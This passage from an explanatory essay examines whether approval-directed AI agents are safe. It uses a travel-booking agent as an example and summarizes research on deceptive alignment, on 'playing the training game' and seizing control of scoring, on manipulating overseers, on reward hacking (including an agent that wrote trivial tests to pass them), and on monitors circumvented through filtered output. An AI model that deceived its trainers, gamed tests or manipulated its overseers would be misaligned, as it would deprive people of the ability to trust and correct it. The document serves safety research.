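In all these networks, the look-ahead appears to serve the task the network was trained on. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) explains how a trained system might instead search for ways to meet an objective its designers never chose. Training adjusts a system according to how well its outputs score, so objectives that lead to the same outputs score equally well. Which of them the system learns then depends on other things, such as which one the network can represent most simply.

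Suppose an agent learns to book travel from Hugh's ratings and develops an internal search during training. The search might serve any of the objectives below.

| Objective of the search | Ordinary booking | Hugh is wavering about the trip | Nobody will check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest rating for this booking | Flight Hugh rates highest | Refundable ticket | Refundable ticket |
| Hugh reaches his conferences | Flight Hugh rates highest | Non-refundable ticket | Non-refundable ticket |
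| The agent runs Hugh's travel for as long as possible | Flight Hugh rates highest | Refundable ticket | Whatever makes Hugh depend on it |

Low ratings in the wavering cases can correct the agent that wants Hugh at his conferences. The agent in the last row is harder to catch if it understands that its designers are training it and will change it when they dislike its bookings. It then has a reason to book what Hugh rates highest until it no longer has to. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment.

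Suppose this agent would gain 1 point by pursuing its own objective during training, before the designers retrained it, and 100 points by pursuing it after training. Waiting is the better plan if the agent thinks it has more than a 1% chance of getting through training with its objective unchanged.

Ajeya Cotra's *Appendices* (2022) cites an experiment in which training left the agent's goal ambiguous, though no deception was involved. Researchers trained an agent to collect a gem in a maze, and the gem was always yellow. When the agent later had to choose between a gem of another color and a yellow object that wasn't a gem, it went for the yellow object. Training had rewarded seeking gems and seeking yellow things equally, and the agent learned to seek yellow things, which was the wrong goal.

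Rating single steps would not have removed this ambiguity, since a step towards a yellow gem gets the same rating whichever feature the agent is following. But the experiment doesn't show that an approval-directed agent would form a goal beyond its present action. The mistaken goal lay inside the maze, and a reflex to move towards yellow would explain the agent's behaviour without any planning. If Hugh were still rating the agent's steps, he could also mark it down as soon as it headed for the wrong object.

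Christiano had a related doubt in his original proposal. He considered a search that treats possible agents as black boxes and selects them for intelligent behaviour. He thought it might eventually find a human-level intelligence, but would give its designers only crude control over what that intelligence was for, and so probably could not produce an approval-directed agent. He later added a note withdrawing this conclusion because he had come to think one could probably build approval-directed agents from powerful black-box search or gradient descent. His priority had become to handle that case or find out exactly what stood in the way, though he did not claim to have removed the obstacle.

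### What approval training adds

A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) discussed a design close to Christiano's. This design, *approval-based amplification*, trains a model to maximize the approval of a person who can consult the model itself. The approval signal concerns a single step, so it is entirely compatible with a myopic agent. But training might still produce an agent that isn't myopic, so the person, with the model's help, also looks inside the model for signs of danger, and training penalizes any they find.

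Hubinger doubts that anyone can draw the line between search and prediction. If he is right, forbidding internal search altogether would be hard, though it would be the simpler rule. He thinks a model that can answer "what is the best action for agent A in this state?" must in effect be running some kind of optimization. Arthur's forecasts of Hugh's ratings can involve such questions, for instance what Hugh would do next. The inspector therefore has to find out what Arthur's search is for.

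Hubinger suggests checking whether a model is myopic, meaning that it chooses its output by some fixed standard and not for the output's consequences. He hopes that every model that passes will be non-deceptive, and that myopia will be easier to verify than the absence of deception, since a deceptive model may be hiding the evidence. He adds that the same check could help produce approval-directed agents. The check requires tools for inspecting networks that are good enough to tell myopic models from non-myopic ones.

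Approval makes the inspection harder in one respect, because the model's score depends on pleasing the person who inspects it. This gives the model an incentive to hide facts from that person, and to obscure its internal workings if those count towards the score. A model that only imitates a person lacks this incentive. Hubinger notes that approval might also help, since a model trained to be useful to its overseer could make the overseer better at inspection. He doesn't say which effect he expects to be larger.

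Cotra considers a model that learns from human feedback on a wide variety of tasks. She expects a capable model to understand that people are training it and how they score its work. Because people make predictable mistakes, a model that works out what will score well will sometimes score higher than one that is simply honest, and training will favour it. She calls this strategy "playing the training game". Once the model has enough power, the best way to secure high scores may be to take control of the scoring.

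Cotra argues that many of the obvious remedies change only the best strategy for getting a high score. In one, a model answers questions for people who believe the Earth is flat, and better-informed people then rate its honesty, which rewards the model for telling the flat-earthers the truth. But the designers eventually run out of better-informed people, and the model can act as though the best available ones were always watching. Cotra thinks making the tasks more varied might even backfire, because simple rules such as "do something basically reasonable" work less well in unfamiliar situations. A model that keeps meeting such situations has more to gain from working out how to score well each time.

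An approval-directed agent plays the training game by definition, because it takes the action it expects Hugh to rate highest. Cotra's model differs because its training gives it credit for rewards over a whole series of actions, and because those rewards are the scores people actually record. *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes a model that cares about the output of a physical scoring process from one that cares about what hypothetical evaluators would think. The first model has a relatively clear reason to interfere with the scoring process, but Carlsmith finds it less clear what the second would do.

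Christiano's definition uses the rating that Hugh *would* give on reflection. But the training data can contain only ratings that someone recorded or that a model of Hugh produced. Those data may fit both the objective of choosing actions Hugh would rate highly and the objective of getting high ratings. The agent Christiano defines has less reason to interfere, but training is not guaranteed to produce it.

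### Would a goal outlast the action?

Carlsmith defines an episode as the stretch of time over which training directly punishes a model for ignoring consequences. Designers may use the word for a shorter period, so he advises checking the details of each training method. For an agent trained myopically on Hugh's recorded ratings, the episode in Carlsmith's sense should be a single action. Even a goal that only concerns whether Hugh gets to Lisbon on Tuesday would then extend "beyond the episode".

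One reason to expect such goals is that goals often have no time limit. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model has five minutes to solve a mathematical problem. It may learn the goal "solve this problem", which doesn't include the five-minute limit. Likewise, "get Hugh to Lisbon" is a natural goal for a travel agent to learn, and something extra is needed to make the agent indifferent to whether Hugh gets there once he has rated the booking.

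A network might also measure time differently from its designers. During training it may learn to finish within a hundred clicks, without learning how many days those clicks could take in the outside world. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals more likely to extend past the episode. Training might also first produce a tangle of impulses, and the model might later reflect on them and decide that what it "really wants" lies far in the future. Carlsmith notes that some people have done this, but that others show little interest in it and function perfectly well.

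The main argument against such goals is that a model loses reward whenever it pursues them at the expense of the present task. If the model with the mathematical problem spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it gets a low score. Designers can set up such conflicts by offering a model the chance to give up some reward now to advance its goals later, and penalizing it if it accepts. For Arthur, this could mean giving him many travellers like the wavering Hugh. This method works best before a model understands its own training, because after that a model with long-term plans may recognize the offer as a test and refuse it.

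Training also works by small adjustments, each of which has to improve the score. Carlsmith compares this to trying to turn a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly strengthening some connections in his brain. Small changes seem unlikely to do this, but he doesn't rule it out, because people's intuitions about what small steps can achieve have been wrong before, as with the evolution of eyes.

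The comparison with a person matters because a network may not store its goal in a separate place. Carlsmith contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, where one could swap the goal and leave the rest of the machinery intact, with a "messy" kind made of habits, tastes and impulses. He imagines two people applying for a job on a factory farm. One loves the work, and the other loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. The animal lover will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion interferes. A messy network that did well in training only for the sake of some distant aim might have the same difficulty.

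Leela seems to be messy in this sense, since its habits can override its look-ahead. A network that behaved well only as part of a long-term plan would have to keep its habits under the plan's control, so that it could drop them when the plan required it. Carlsmith suspects that this would take more goal-directedness than a network needs for tasks it can mostly do by habit.

### The case against fixed goals

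Hubinger and Cotra both expect training to give a model lasting preferences about the world. The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* challenges that assumption. It grants that future systems will have goals in an ordinary sense. A rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever will walk six if someone moves the lever further away, so it is reasonable to say the rat is trying to reach the lever. Similarly, an AI assistant may try to get its user to a meeting on Thursday. But if its next task is a scientific question, it tries to answer that, and the two tasks need not serve a single underlying goal.

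One argument for lasting goals is that training favours simplicity, and "bring about X" is simpler than "bring about X, but only in these circumstances". The essay replies that a deceptive system needs everything a helpful one needs, including the ability to understand each task and what people want from it. It must also have a separate long-term goal and watch for a chance to act on it. None of this extra machinery improves its score, so training should tend to gradually remove it.

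Another argument for expecting deceptive models relies on counting possible goals. Almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to behave well during training, but only one goal is exactly what people want, so a deceptive model might seem more likely. The essay responds with a parody by the researcher Quintin Pope, in which an image generator secretly draws a llama in its early layers and deletes it before producing the requested picture. The generator could draw a great many different llamas, but that is no reason to think it draws any. Similarly, the number of possible long-term goals matters only if there is already some reason to expect a model to have one.

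The essay argues, against Cotra, that "reward" has a clear meaning only inside training. To seize control of the world's scoring machinery, a model would have to extend the idea of reward to situations where nobody is scoring it, and then care about that extended version for its own sake. A model could do just as well in training by pleasing its raters when it has them and falling back on familiar behaviour when it doesn't. The essay compares such a model to people who lose their religious faith and don't keep trying to do what God would have wanted if he existed.

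These replies are persuasive about an agent with one fixed goal across all its work. They are weaker as a defence of approval-direction, which requires the agent to choose every action by Hugh's rating. The essay itself predicts that AI systems will form temporary goals that extend past the end of an episode, such as getting someone to Thursday's meeting. An agent with that goal isn't planning to take over anything, but it may still buy the non-refundable ticket. It has stopped choosing by Hugh's rating, even if its goal disappears when it moves on to the next task.

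The claim that one-step feedback does not select for concern about later events is also weaker if Hugh rates actions by their expected results. Carlsmith describes a company that rewards a model for actions that look likely to increase long-term profit. The model may aim only for the reward, but if the company judges the actions well enough, a model that actually pursues long-term profit could score highest.

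Ratings of this kind give no such support to the agent that wants to run Hugh's travel forever, unless Hugh approves of that too. If this agent arises, it will be because its goal happened to come with something useful, or because training was too loose to remove it. Carlsmith calls this looseness "slack" and is unsure how much of it real training has.

### Agents inside a predictor

A predictor might be dangerous even if neither its designers nor its training gave it a goal, because one of the hypotheses it uses could contain agents of its own. Christiano raised this possibility for the *universal prior*, the rule by which Solomonoff induction assigns initial weights to hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a computer program *p* that outputs predictions. If its length is ℓ(p) bits, its weight is proportional to

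$$2^{-\ell(p)}$$

A very short program can describe a whole universe with simple laws. If that universe runs for long enough, it may contain intelligent beings, some of whom may realize that predictors elsewhere use programs like theirs as hypotheses. By controlling the part of their universe that the program outputs, they could influence such a predictor's forecasts. They would give correct predictions until they had built up trust, then a false one when an important decision depended on it.

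This hypothesis might even be shorter than the honest one. An honest program has to describe our universe and specify where in it the predictor's data come from. The beings can work out which data are likely to matter, so their program does not have to include that information. If the honest program takes, say, 1,000 bits and theirs takes 990, theirs gets 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight. If Arthur relied on such a predictor to forecast Hugh's ratings, it might be accurate for years and then predict a rating of 1 for an action that serves the beings. Arthur would take that action even though his own rule for choosing actions was working as intended.

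The main reply is that no real predictor works like this. Hubinger points out that the argument relies on a limit no computer can reach, and that approximations with realistic amounts of computing could be completely fine. The universal prior penalizes a program for its length but not for its running time. Simulating a universe until it produces intelligent life, to predict what Hugh thinks of a flight, would take vastly more computing than a rough model of Hugh, and more than a trained network can do. The remaining worry is about agents small enough to fit inside a network, and Hubinger considers it very much an open question whether deceptive optimization of this kind would occur in practice.

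Carlsmith describes a related argument in a footnote, in which the agent suspects that it is in a simulation itself, so the predictor need not contain simulated beings. An agent that cares only about its immediate reward might come to believe that it is probably in a simulation run by AI systems that have already taken over the world, and that they will reward it for helping AI systems to take over. He regards this as highly speculative, since it depends on disputed ideas about how an agent should reason about its own location and on several further guesses. Who enters the rating matters a great deal if the agent is trying to predict whatever rating will be entered, but rewards from anyone other than Hugh are irrelevant if it is trying to predict what Hugh would say on reflection.

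## How hard does the agent search for flaws in the overseer's judgement?

An approval-directed agent can do harm without having any goals for the world. Some of Hugh's ratings are too high, and an agent that always takes the highest-rated action tends to pick the actions he has overrated. In the refund example, Arthur sent the one message in 1,000 whose false claim Hugh would overlook. If Arthur had considered only ten of those messages, chosen at random, he would have had a 99% chance of missing it. His motives would have been the same, but he would have searched less.

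### Caring about the evaluation

Turner argued with Ngo in 2020 that approval need not lead to power-seeking. By 2022 he thought designers should give up on approval-directed agents, along with every other scheme that motivates an agent to get high scores from an evaluator.

Turner imagined a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care about working hard, or she can make him care about doing things that she would evaluate as working hard. In the second case, he has a reason to look for whatever would fool her. If copying out notes impresses her more than struggling with a difficult problem, he copies out notes. He can go wrong in the first case too. One reader suggested that he might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would help him concentrate, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said that the son would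 be doing it by mistake, whereas in the second case he is searching for errors in his mother's judgement.

Turner argued that the agent would look for plans the evaluator would misjudge, which is different from tampering with the scores. This would happen even if the evaluator were purely hypothetical, such as Albert Einstein after thinking about a plan for a while. Defining approval as Hugh's rating *on reflection* therefore leaves fewer mistakes to find but doesn't stop the agent looking for them. Christiano had expected that if Arthur turned out to be smarter than Hugh thought, the only problem would be that some of Arthur's intelligence went unused. Turner's argument implies that Arthur would use it to find Hugh's errors. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator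 was reasonably smarter than the agent.

Shah was not convinced that the two children are so different. Turner's code sketch of an agent that cares about diamonds directly contained a loop that kept changing a plan as long as an internal estimate of the resulting diamonds went up. Shah asked why that was not also a search for high evaluations. Turner answered that the two kinds of agent would come up with different plans in the first place. Training that rewards high scores from an evaluator teaches an agent about the evaluator, so the agent will readily think of studying how the evaluator works. An agent that learned to make diamonds will mostly think of plans that involve diamonds.

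Shah thought this made everything depend on the agent's training, which Turner had not described. The mother might just as easily end up with a child who values challenges, enrols in ever harder courses and gets worse grades. Shah said he still had no definition of Turner's category that included approval-directed agents and excluded Turner's own design.

Turner is right that the danger depends on where the options come from as well as on how the agent ranks them. Arthur will seldom encounter a serious flaw in Hugh's judgement if he picks the best of ten ordinary drafts, but he is much more likely to encounter one if he composes each draft to get the highest possible rating.

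Turner also conceded that approval-directed agents search over actions, and that there are exponentially fewer actions than plans. He thought the problem should be fairly mild if the agent chooses from only a small set of actions. But he expected a smart agent to find seriously misleading actions if an action could be as rich as a three-paragraph description in English.

### One action or a whole sequence

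A commenter on Christiano's original proposal had raised a similar problem. Suppose a computer with unlimited computing power runs an exact simulation of Hugh. For every action Arthur could take, a copy of Hugh reads a detailed description of it and sets a dial to show how much he approves. The commenter expected this procedure to find a sequence of actions that brainwashes Hugh into approving.

Christiano replied that Arthur would find such a sequence only if it searched over sequences and asked Hugh to judge each one as a whole. A search over individual actions finds only individual actions that lead Hugh to approve. He added that the selected sequence need not do any damage when Arthur carries it out, because the brainwashing happens when Hugh reads the description.

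Arthur can be far less likely to come across a description that deranges Hugh if he chooses one step at a time than if he searches through complete plans. Suppose he has ten options at each of 20 steps, and one description in a billion would derange Hugh. There are 10^20 complete plans, so a search through all of them would include about 100 billion deranging descriptions. If Arthur chooses one step at a time, Hugh reads only 200 descriptions, and the chance that any of them deranges him is about one in five million.

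But suppose Arthur's next action is to write a three-paragraph letter. If the letter is 300 words long and uses a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^1200 possible letters, far more than the number of 20-step plans. Hugh judges the letter as a whole, so although Arthur searches over single actions, the search covers every argument that fits into three paragraphs. No computer could check them all, but Arthur doesn't need to if he is good at working out what Hugh would find persuasive. Christiano's reply therefore works for small actions but mostly fails when an action is a substantial piece of writing.

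Hugh could instead rate each word of the letter as Arthur writes it. Arthur would then choose from 10,000 options at a time, and no single word is likely to brainwash anyone. But Hugh can't tell whether "therefore" is a good next word without predicting roughly how the rest of the letter will go.

### A novel written one paragraph at a time

Ngo thought that this sort of prediction would expose the overseer to manipulation again. He imagined a myopically trained agent that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, and assumed that no single paragraph is long enough to manipulate anyone. The agent has planned a good novel with a lot of pro-AI propaganda spread across its paragraphs. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, so she reads the propaganda in her own forecast. It influences her slightly, she gives the first paragraph a slightly higher rating,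 and training reinforces the thinking that produced the plan.

The supervisor might predict only that the book will contain propaganda, not what it will say. Ngo replied that she then wouldn't know whether the propaganda would help sell the book. More generally, a supervisor who can't foresee the details of an agent's later work can't reward plans that depend on those details. If she is training an agent to build a rocket, she has to see why a particular bolt is a good choice months before the agent uses it. Engineering usually requires more precision than persuasion, so Ngo thought that forecasts good enough to supervise a rocket would probably also be good enough to reproduce manipulative text. He did not rule out forecasts that were precise enough to supervise the rocket but not to reproduce the text.

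The claim looks weaker if the supervisor has other ways to judge. She could ask the agent to justify the bolt in writing, or ask an assistant to summarize the later chapters. A summary saying that chapter nine argues for government by machines would be much less persuasive than the chapter itself. But justifications and summaries can also be written to persuade, and an agent that wants her approval may be the one writing them. Ngo's example also starts with an agent that has already planned the propaganda. It shows how rating single paragraphs could fail to remove such a plan, but gives less reason to expect the plan to arise.

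Ngo accepted that his argument might not cover agents that learn to imitate their supervisor. Their score depends on how closely their text matches hers, so she never has to predict the text's effects. But he doubted that imitators would keep up with agents trained in other ways.

### What a stronger search gains

A simple model shows how much an agent gains from considering more options, and how much of the gain is an illusion. Suppose each action has a true value V, and Hugh's rating is V plus an error X. Let V and X be independent and follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Arthur considers N actions and takes the one with the highest rating, a procedure called *best-of-N*. If m_N stands for the expected maximum of N standard normal numbers, then

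$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \mathbb{E}[X] = \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{2}}$$

for the action he takes. Value and error contribute equally to the ratings, so on average they contribute equally to the winning one.

| Actions considered | Expected rating of the winner | True value | Error | Value of the truly best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

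Arthur always takes an action that is only half as good as its rating. If he knows this, he can halve every rating to get an accurate forecast, but the ratings stay in the same order, so he still takes the same action.

However, in this model, the true value of the chosen action keeps rising as the agent searches harder for high ratings. The actions it finds will be overrated but still good, and even the millionth candidate is worth considering. Turner's pessimism is justified only if the rating errors behave worse than they do in this model.

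### When a few errors are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that much depends on how often very large errors occur. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

Errors that follow a bell curve are light-tailed, because very large ones are vanishingly rare.

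For a heavy-tailed example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. The largest error is then typically around 10 among 1,000 actions and around 100 among a million. True values still follow the bell curve, so the best action in a million is worth only about 4.9. An error of 100 outweighs that, so the top-rated action is the one with the largest error. Its expected value falls from about 0.4 when Arthur considers 1,000 actions to 0.04 when he considers a million, which is close to the expected value of 0 for an action chosen at random.

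Developers who train language models on human ratings usually try to prevent this by penalizing the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities of outputs before and after training. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can get an arbitrarily high average rating while staying arbitrarily close to the original and being no more useful.

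In the 1/x³ example, one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. If the model produces such outputs 1% of the time, its average rating rises by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Errors above 100,000 occur only once in 10^15 outputs. If the model produces those once in 10,000 times, its average rating also rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.002. The model then behaves almost exactly as before, but occasionally produces an output with an extremely high rating.

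Kwa and colleagues point out that a limit on the size of ratings prevents this, and Hugh's ratings run only from 0 to 1. But a limit creates other difficulties. In their example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. Limiting the ratings also doesn't limit the harm an action can do. Hugh could still give 0.95 to an action that would ruin him, because he hasn't noticed that it would.

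They also proved that with light-tailed errors that are independent of value, usefulness can grow without limit as the penalty is relaxed. Independence matters a great deal, even when the ratings are right on average at every level of value. In one of their examples, true values follow a standard bell curve, and Hugh rates every action perfectly except the mediocre ones (those within one standard deviation of the average), where his errors have a standard deviation of 2. Among a million actions, the best one gets a rating of about 5, but some mediocre action gets nearly 10 by luck, so Arthur takes that one.

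### Searching against learned judges

Experiments can partly settle which of these cases is realistic. Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that learns from human comparisons to score a language model's responses, and then search for responses with high scores. The reward model corresponds to Arthur's predictions of Hugh's ratings.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also ran a program that repeatedly changed a text to raise its score. The highest score was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, so the program found no enormous errors. They could not rule out that a stronger search would find some.

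Yet earlier experiments had found that too much search does harm. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that as a language model was optimised for a reward model's score and moved further from its original behaviour, its responses first improved and then got worse, as measured by a larger reward model that stood in for human judges. Kwa and colleagues thought that errors and value were probably not independent in those experiments, because the features that a reward model overrates may also make a response worse.

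Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much search a given amount of feedback can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small model then chose from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The researchers recorded how good the chosen response was by the large model's standard, at whichever number of responses gave the best result.

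If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the search is allowed, their theory predicts that the gain in true value is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Once K exceeds roughly log M, the agent's further search either exploits the judge's errors or gains nothing. The experiments closely fitted the predicted dependence on M, and Aouad and colleagues compare the process to choosing among independent normal random numbers using noisy comparisons, much as in the table above. Feedback has severely diminishing returns under this formula, since doubling the gain would mean raising M to its fourth power, from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

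These experiments treat the large model's judgement as correct by definition. They show what happens when Arthur searches against an imperfect prediction of Hugh's judgement, but they don't test the effect of Hugh's own mistakes, which no number of comparisons would correct.

Researchers disagree about whether the decline is inevitable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes improvement followed by decline as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-N. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) is more cautious. It reviews results in which quality can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. An imperfect score does not cause a decline by itself, since a judge who rates every response one point too high still picks the same response as a perfect judge. The outcome depends on whether the errors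 favour the kind of response that the search is likely to find.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning made a legal model worse at its job. The model's score rose during training, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and much more legal jargon. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% while the KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a penalty on KL divergence would have been small.

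One possible remedy is to distrust high scores where the judge is likely to be wrong. Developers can combine several reward models, or pessimistically lower the scores of uncertain cases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which takes the pessimistic approach, notes that combining reward models reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it, and takes a lot of compute. With either method, the agent still looks for the highest score, so it will find any mistakes that remain.

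### Sampling instead of maximizing

Jessica Taylor proposed limiting the search. The problem she addressed is broader than approval. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the *quantilizer*, starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as what a competent human assistant might do. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

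With q = 0.01, for instance, Arthur would imagine the many refund messages that a human assistant might write, keep the 1% with the highest predicted ratings and send one of those at random. This gives a guarantee about harm. If D(a) is the probability of an action under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer takes that action with a probability of at most D(a)/q. Whatever harm the ratings have missed, it therefore satisfies

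$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[\text{harm}]$$

Nobody needs to know what the harm is, or which actions cause it, for this to hold.

The table below shows what is given up to get the guarantee, using the earlier model in which value and error are independent and normally distributed. It assumes that the human assistant would do something disastrous one time in 10,000.

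| Fraction q | Expected true value | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate the assistant) | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 2.4 | 1 in 10 |

Each step down the table adds less value than the one before and multiplies the possible danger by ten. Best-of-N has a similar guarantee if the N candidates are drawn from the trusted distribution. An action can only win if it is among the N draws, so it is at most N times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. The guarantee does not hold if Arthur composes the candidates himself.

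Quantilizers depend heavily on the trusted distribution. *when to use quantilization* states the underlying assumption that a teacher may forget to penalize some failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If human assistants often exaggerate in refund letters and Hugh's ratings reward it, the top 1% of letters will be full of exaggerations. A quantilizer will also rarely find a strategy that no human assistant would think of, so it gives up much of the benefit of an agent more capable than people. When the common actions are all about equally good, it has little advantage over imitation.

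The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires six particular steps, each of which a human assistant would take one time in ten, so that the assistant completes the series one time in a million. If all six steps are in the top tenth by rating, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always takes them and causes the disaster. Each step is ten times as likely as before, which is the most the guarantee allows, but the series is a million times as likely. Limiting the search over single actions does not limit the sequence, which is the reverse of the situation in Christiano's reply about brainwashing.

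### A second learner that raises objections

Christiano still had the agent maximize its ratings but tried to make them better. *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes an agent with two learning systems, A and B. A proposes an action, and about 99% of the time the agent carries it out. The rest of the time, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't challenge it, the action goes ahead and B scores 0. If B challenges it, a human operator examines the proposal with the help of other approval-directed agents. She gives A a score of 1 or −1 depending on whether the action seems good, and scores B the same way on whether the challenge was appropriate. The agent then discards the proposal and asks A for another.

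A therefore learns to propose actions that can survive an objection. If Arthur's false refund claim would fool Hugh only because Hugh didn't check it, B can earn a point by challenging it and giving him a reason to check. A challenge earns B 2p − 1 points on average, where p is the probability that B persuades the operator, so B should stay silent whenever p is below one half. The design can't expose a flaw that the operator would fail to recognize even with all her assistants' help, since B would lose a point for raising it.

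Christiano divided attacks into those an operator can recover from and those she can't. She can usually recover from a deceptive argument, because B or another agent can rebut it. She can't recover from a threat against her or from an attack on her computer that registers her approval before B has been consulted. He hoped she could find weaknesses by running the procedure and then fix them, but acknowledged that this works only for failures that are not catastrophic. The reviews shape what A learns but don't block most of what it does, so if A comes up with a new and disastrous action, it has about a 99% chance of carrying it out before anyone looks.

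The design also reduces performance, because A must be able to explain its actions. Christiano's example is a system that flies a drone. Training it on how well the drone flies is much easier than training it to explain to a person why a particular motor adjustment was right. He did not expect a version built with the technology of the time to match the best existing systems in most fields. The operator's assistants would also have to keep up with A as it improved, a problem he said nobody had studied.

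An earlier version of the design included a "watchdog", a slightly less intelligent system that would filter the output of A and B before the operator saw it. Christiano removed it after realizing that A and B could communicate with the watchdog through the output it was filtering, so its limited intelligence guaranteed nothing. He wrote that this might be a bad omen of other surprises. He suggested that training A to imitate people instead of seeking approval might avoid the remaining problems, as might internal approval-direction, which would let the operator disapprove of a search for security flaws before it found any.

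## What happened when agents were trained on approval of single steps?

Researchers were training agents on people's ratings before Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. In 2012 Knox and Stone studied how far-sighted an agent should be when it learns from human reward, and found that short-sighted learning can work. One possible advantage is that a short-sighted agent has no reason to put off finishing a task to collect more reward. Suppose Hugh gives a robot a point for every step towards a door ten steps away. A robot that maximizes its total over 100 steps can earn over 50 points by stopping just short of the door and stepping back and forth. A robot that maximizes only its next rating walks through the door and earns ten.

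In 2017 MacGlashan and colleagues introduced COACH, a training method based on their finding that people's feedback depends on how the agent currently behaves. Hugh might praise a robot's clumsy turn early in training but stop praising the same turn once the robot has improved, so his rating M(s,a) depends on more than the situation and the action. Farquhar and colleagues note that human feedback also often reflects foresight. But these studies did not focus on reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want.

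### The MONA objective

Farquhar and colleagues published Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) in January 2025. They cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar idea, which they set out to formalize and test. They aim to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, in which an agent can get the high reward only by combining two or more steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest Q-value, which counts later rewards as well as the present one. MONA drops the later rewards and adds a term for approval:

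$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \big)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The researchers cut each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to the reward if it isn't already included, and run the usual training algorithm on the pieces.

A multi-step hack needs a preparatory step that leads to reward only later. Ordinary training reinforces that step by crediting it with the later reward. Under MONA, the step has to score well by itself. If Hugh cannot see what it is for, he has no reason to rate it above a straightforward alternative, even if he doesn't recognize it as part of a harmful plan. The agent can still do things whose benefits come much later if Hugh foresees those benefits and approves.

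The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Training gives the agent an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward the action is meant to maximize. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state. MONA does not count later rewards towards the present action, so only the paths through the present state, reward and approval remain.

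MONA agents can also outperform an expert they learn from. When the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would collect after it, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert then took over. Because the agent does this at every step, its expected reward is at least as high as the expert's.

### Writing tests and then passing them

The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. Both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward from the second step was also used to train the first.

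In the first task, the agent read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. A second copy of the model graded each test on whether its input was valid and its expected output correct, but not on whether the tests covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote a program and was rewarded for the fraction of its own tests that the program passed. The grades for the tests had a tenth of the weight of this reward.

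In a made-up example, a thorough set of tests gets a grade of 0.9 and the agent's program passes 70% of them, while a trivial set gets 0.8 and the program passes them all. Ordinary training adds a tenth of the grade to the pass rate, which gives 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 for the thorough tests and 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 for the trivial ones, so it favours the trivial tests. When the agent writes the tests, MONA counts only the grade part, which is 0.09 for the thorough tests and 0.08 for the trivial ones, so it favours the thorough tests.

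Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent consistently earned more reward in training but did much worse than the MONA agent on a set of good tests not used in training. After about 500 training steps, when asked to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's called Python's sorting function. Returning the list unchanged saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points under a small penalty for long programs, and Farquhar and colleagues think this penalty reinforced the behavior. Later in training, the ordinary agent wrote programs that returned a constant.

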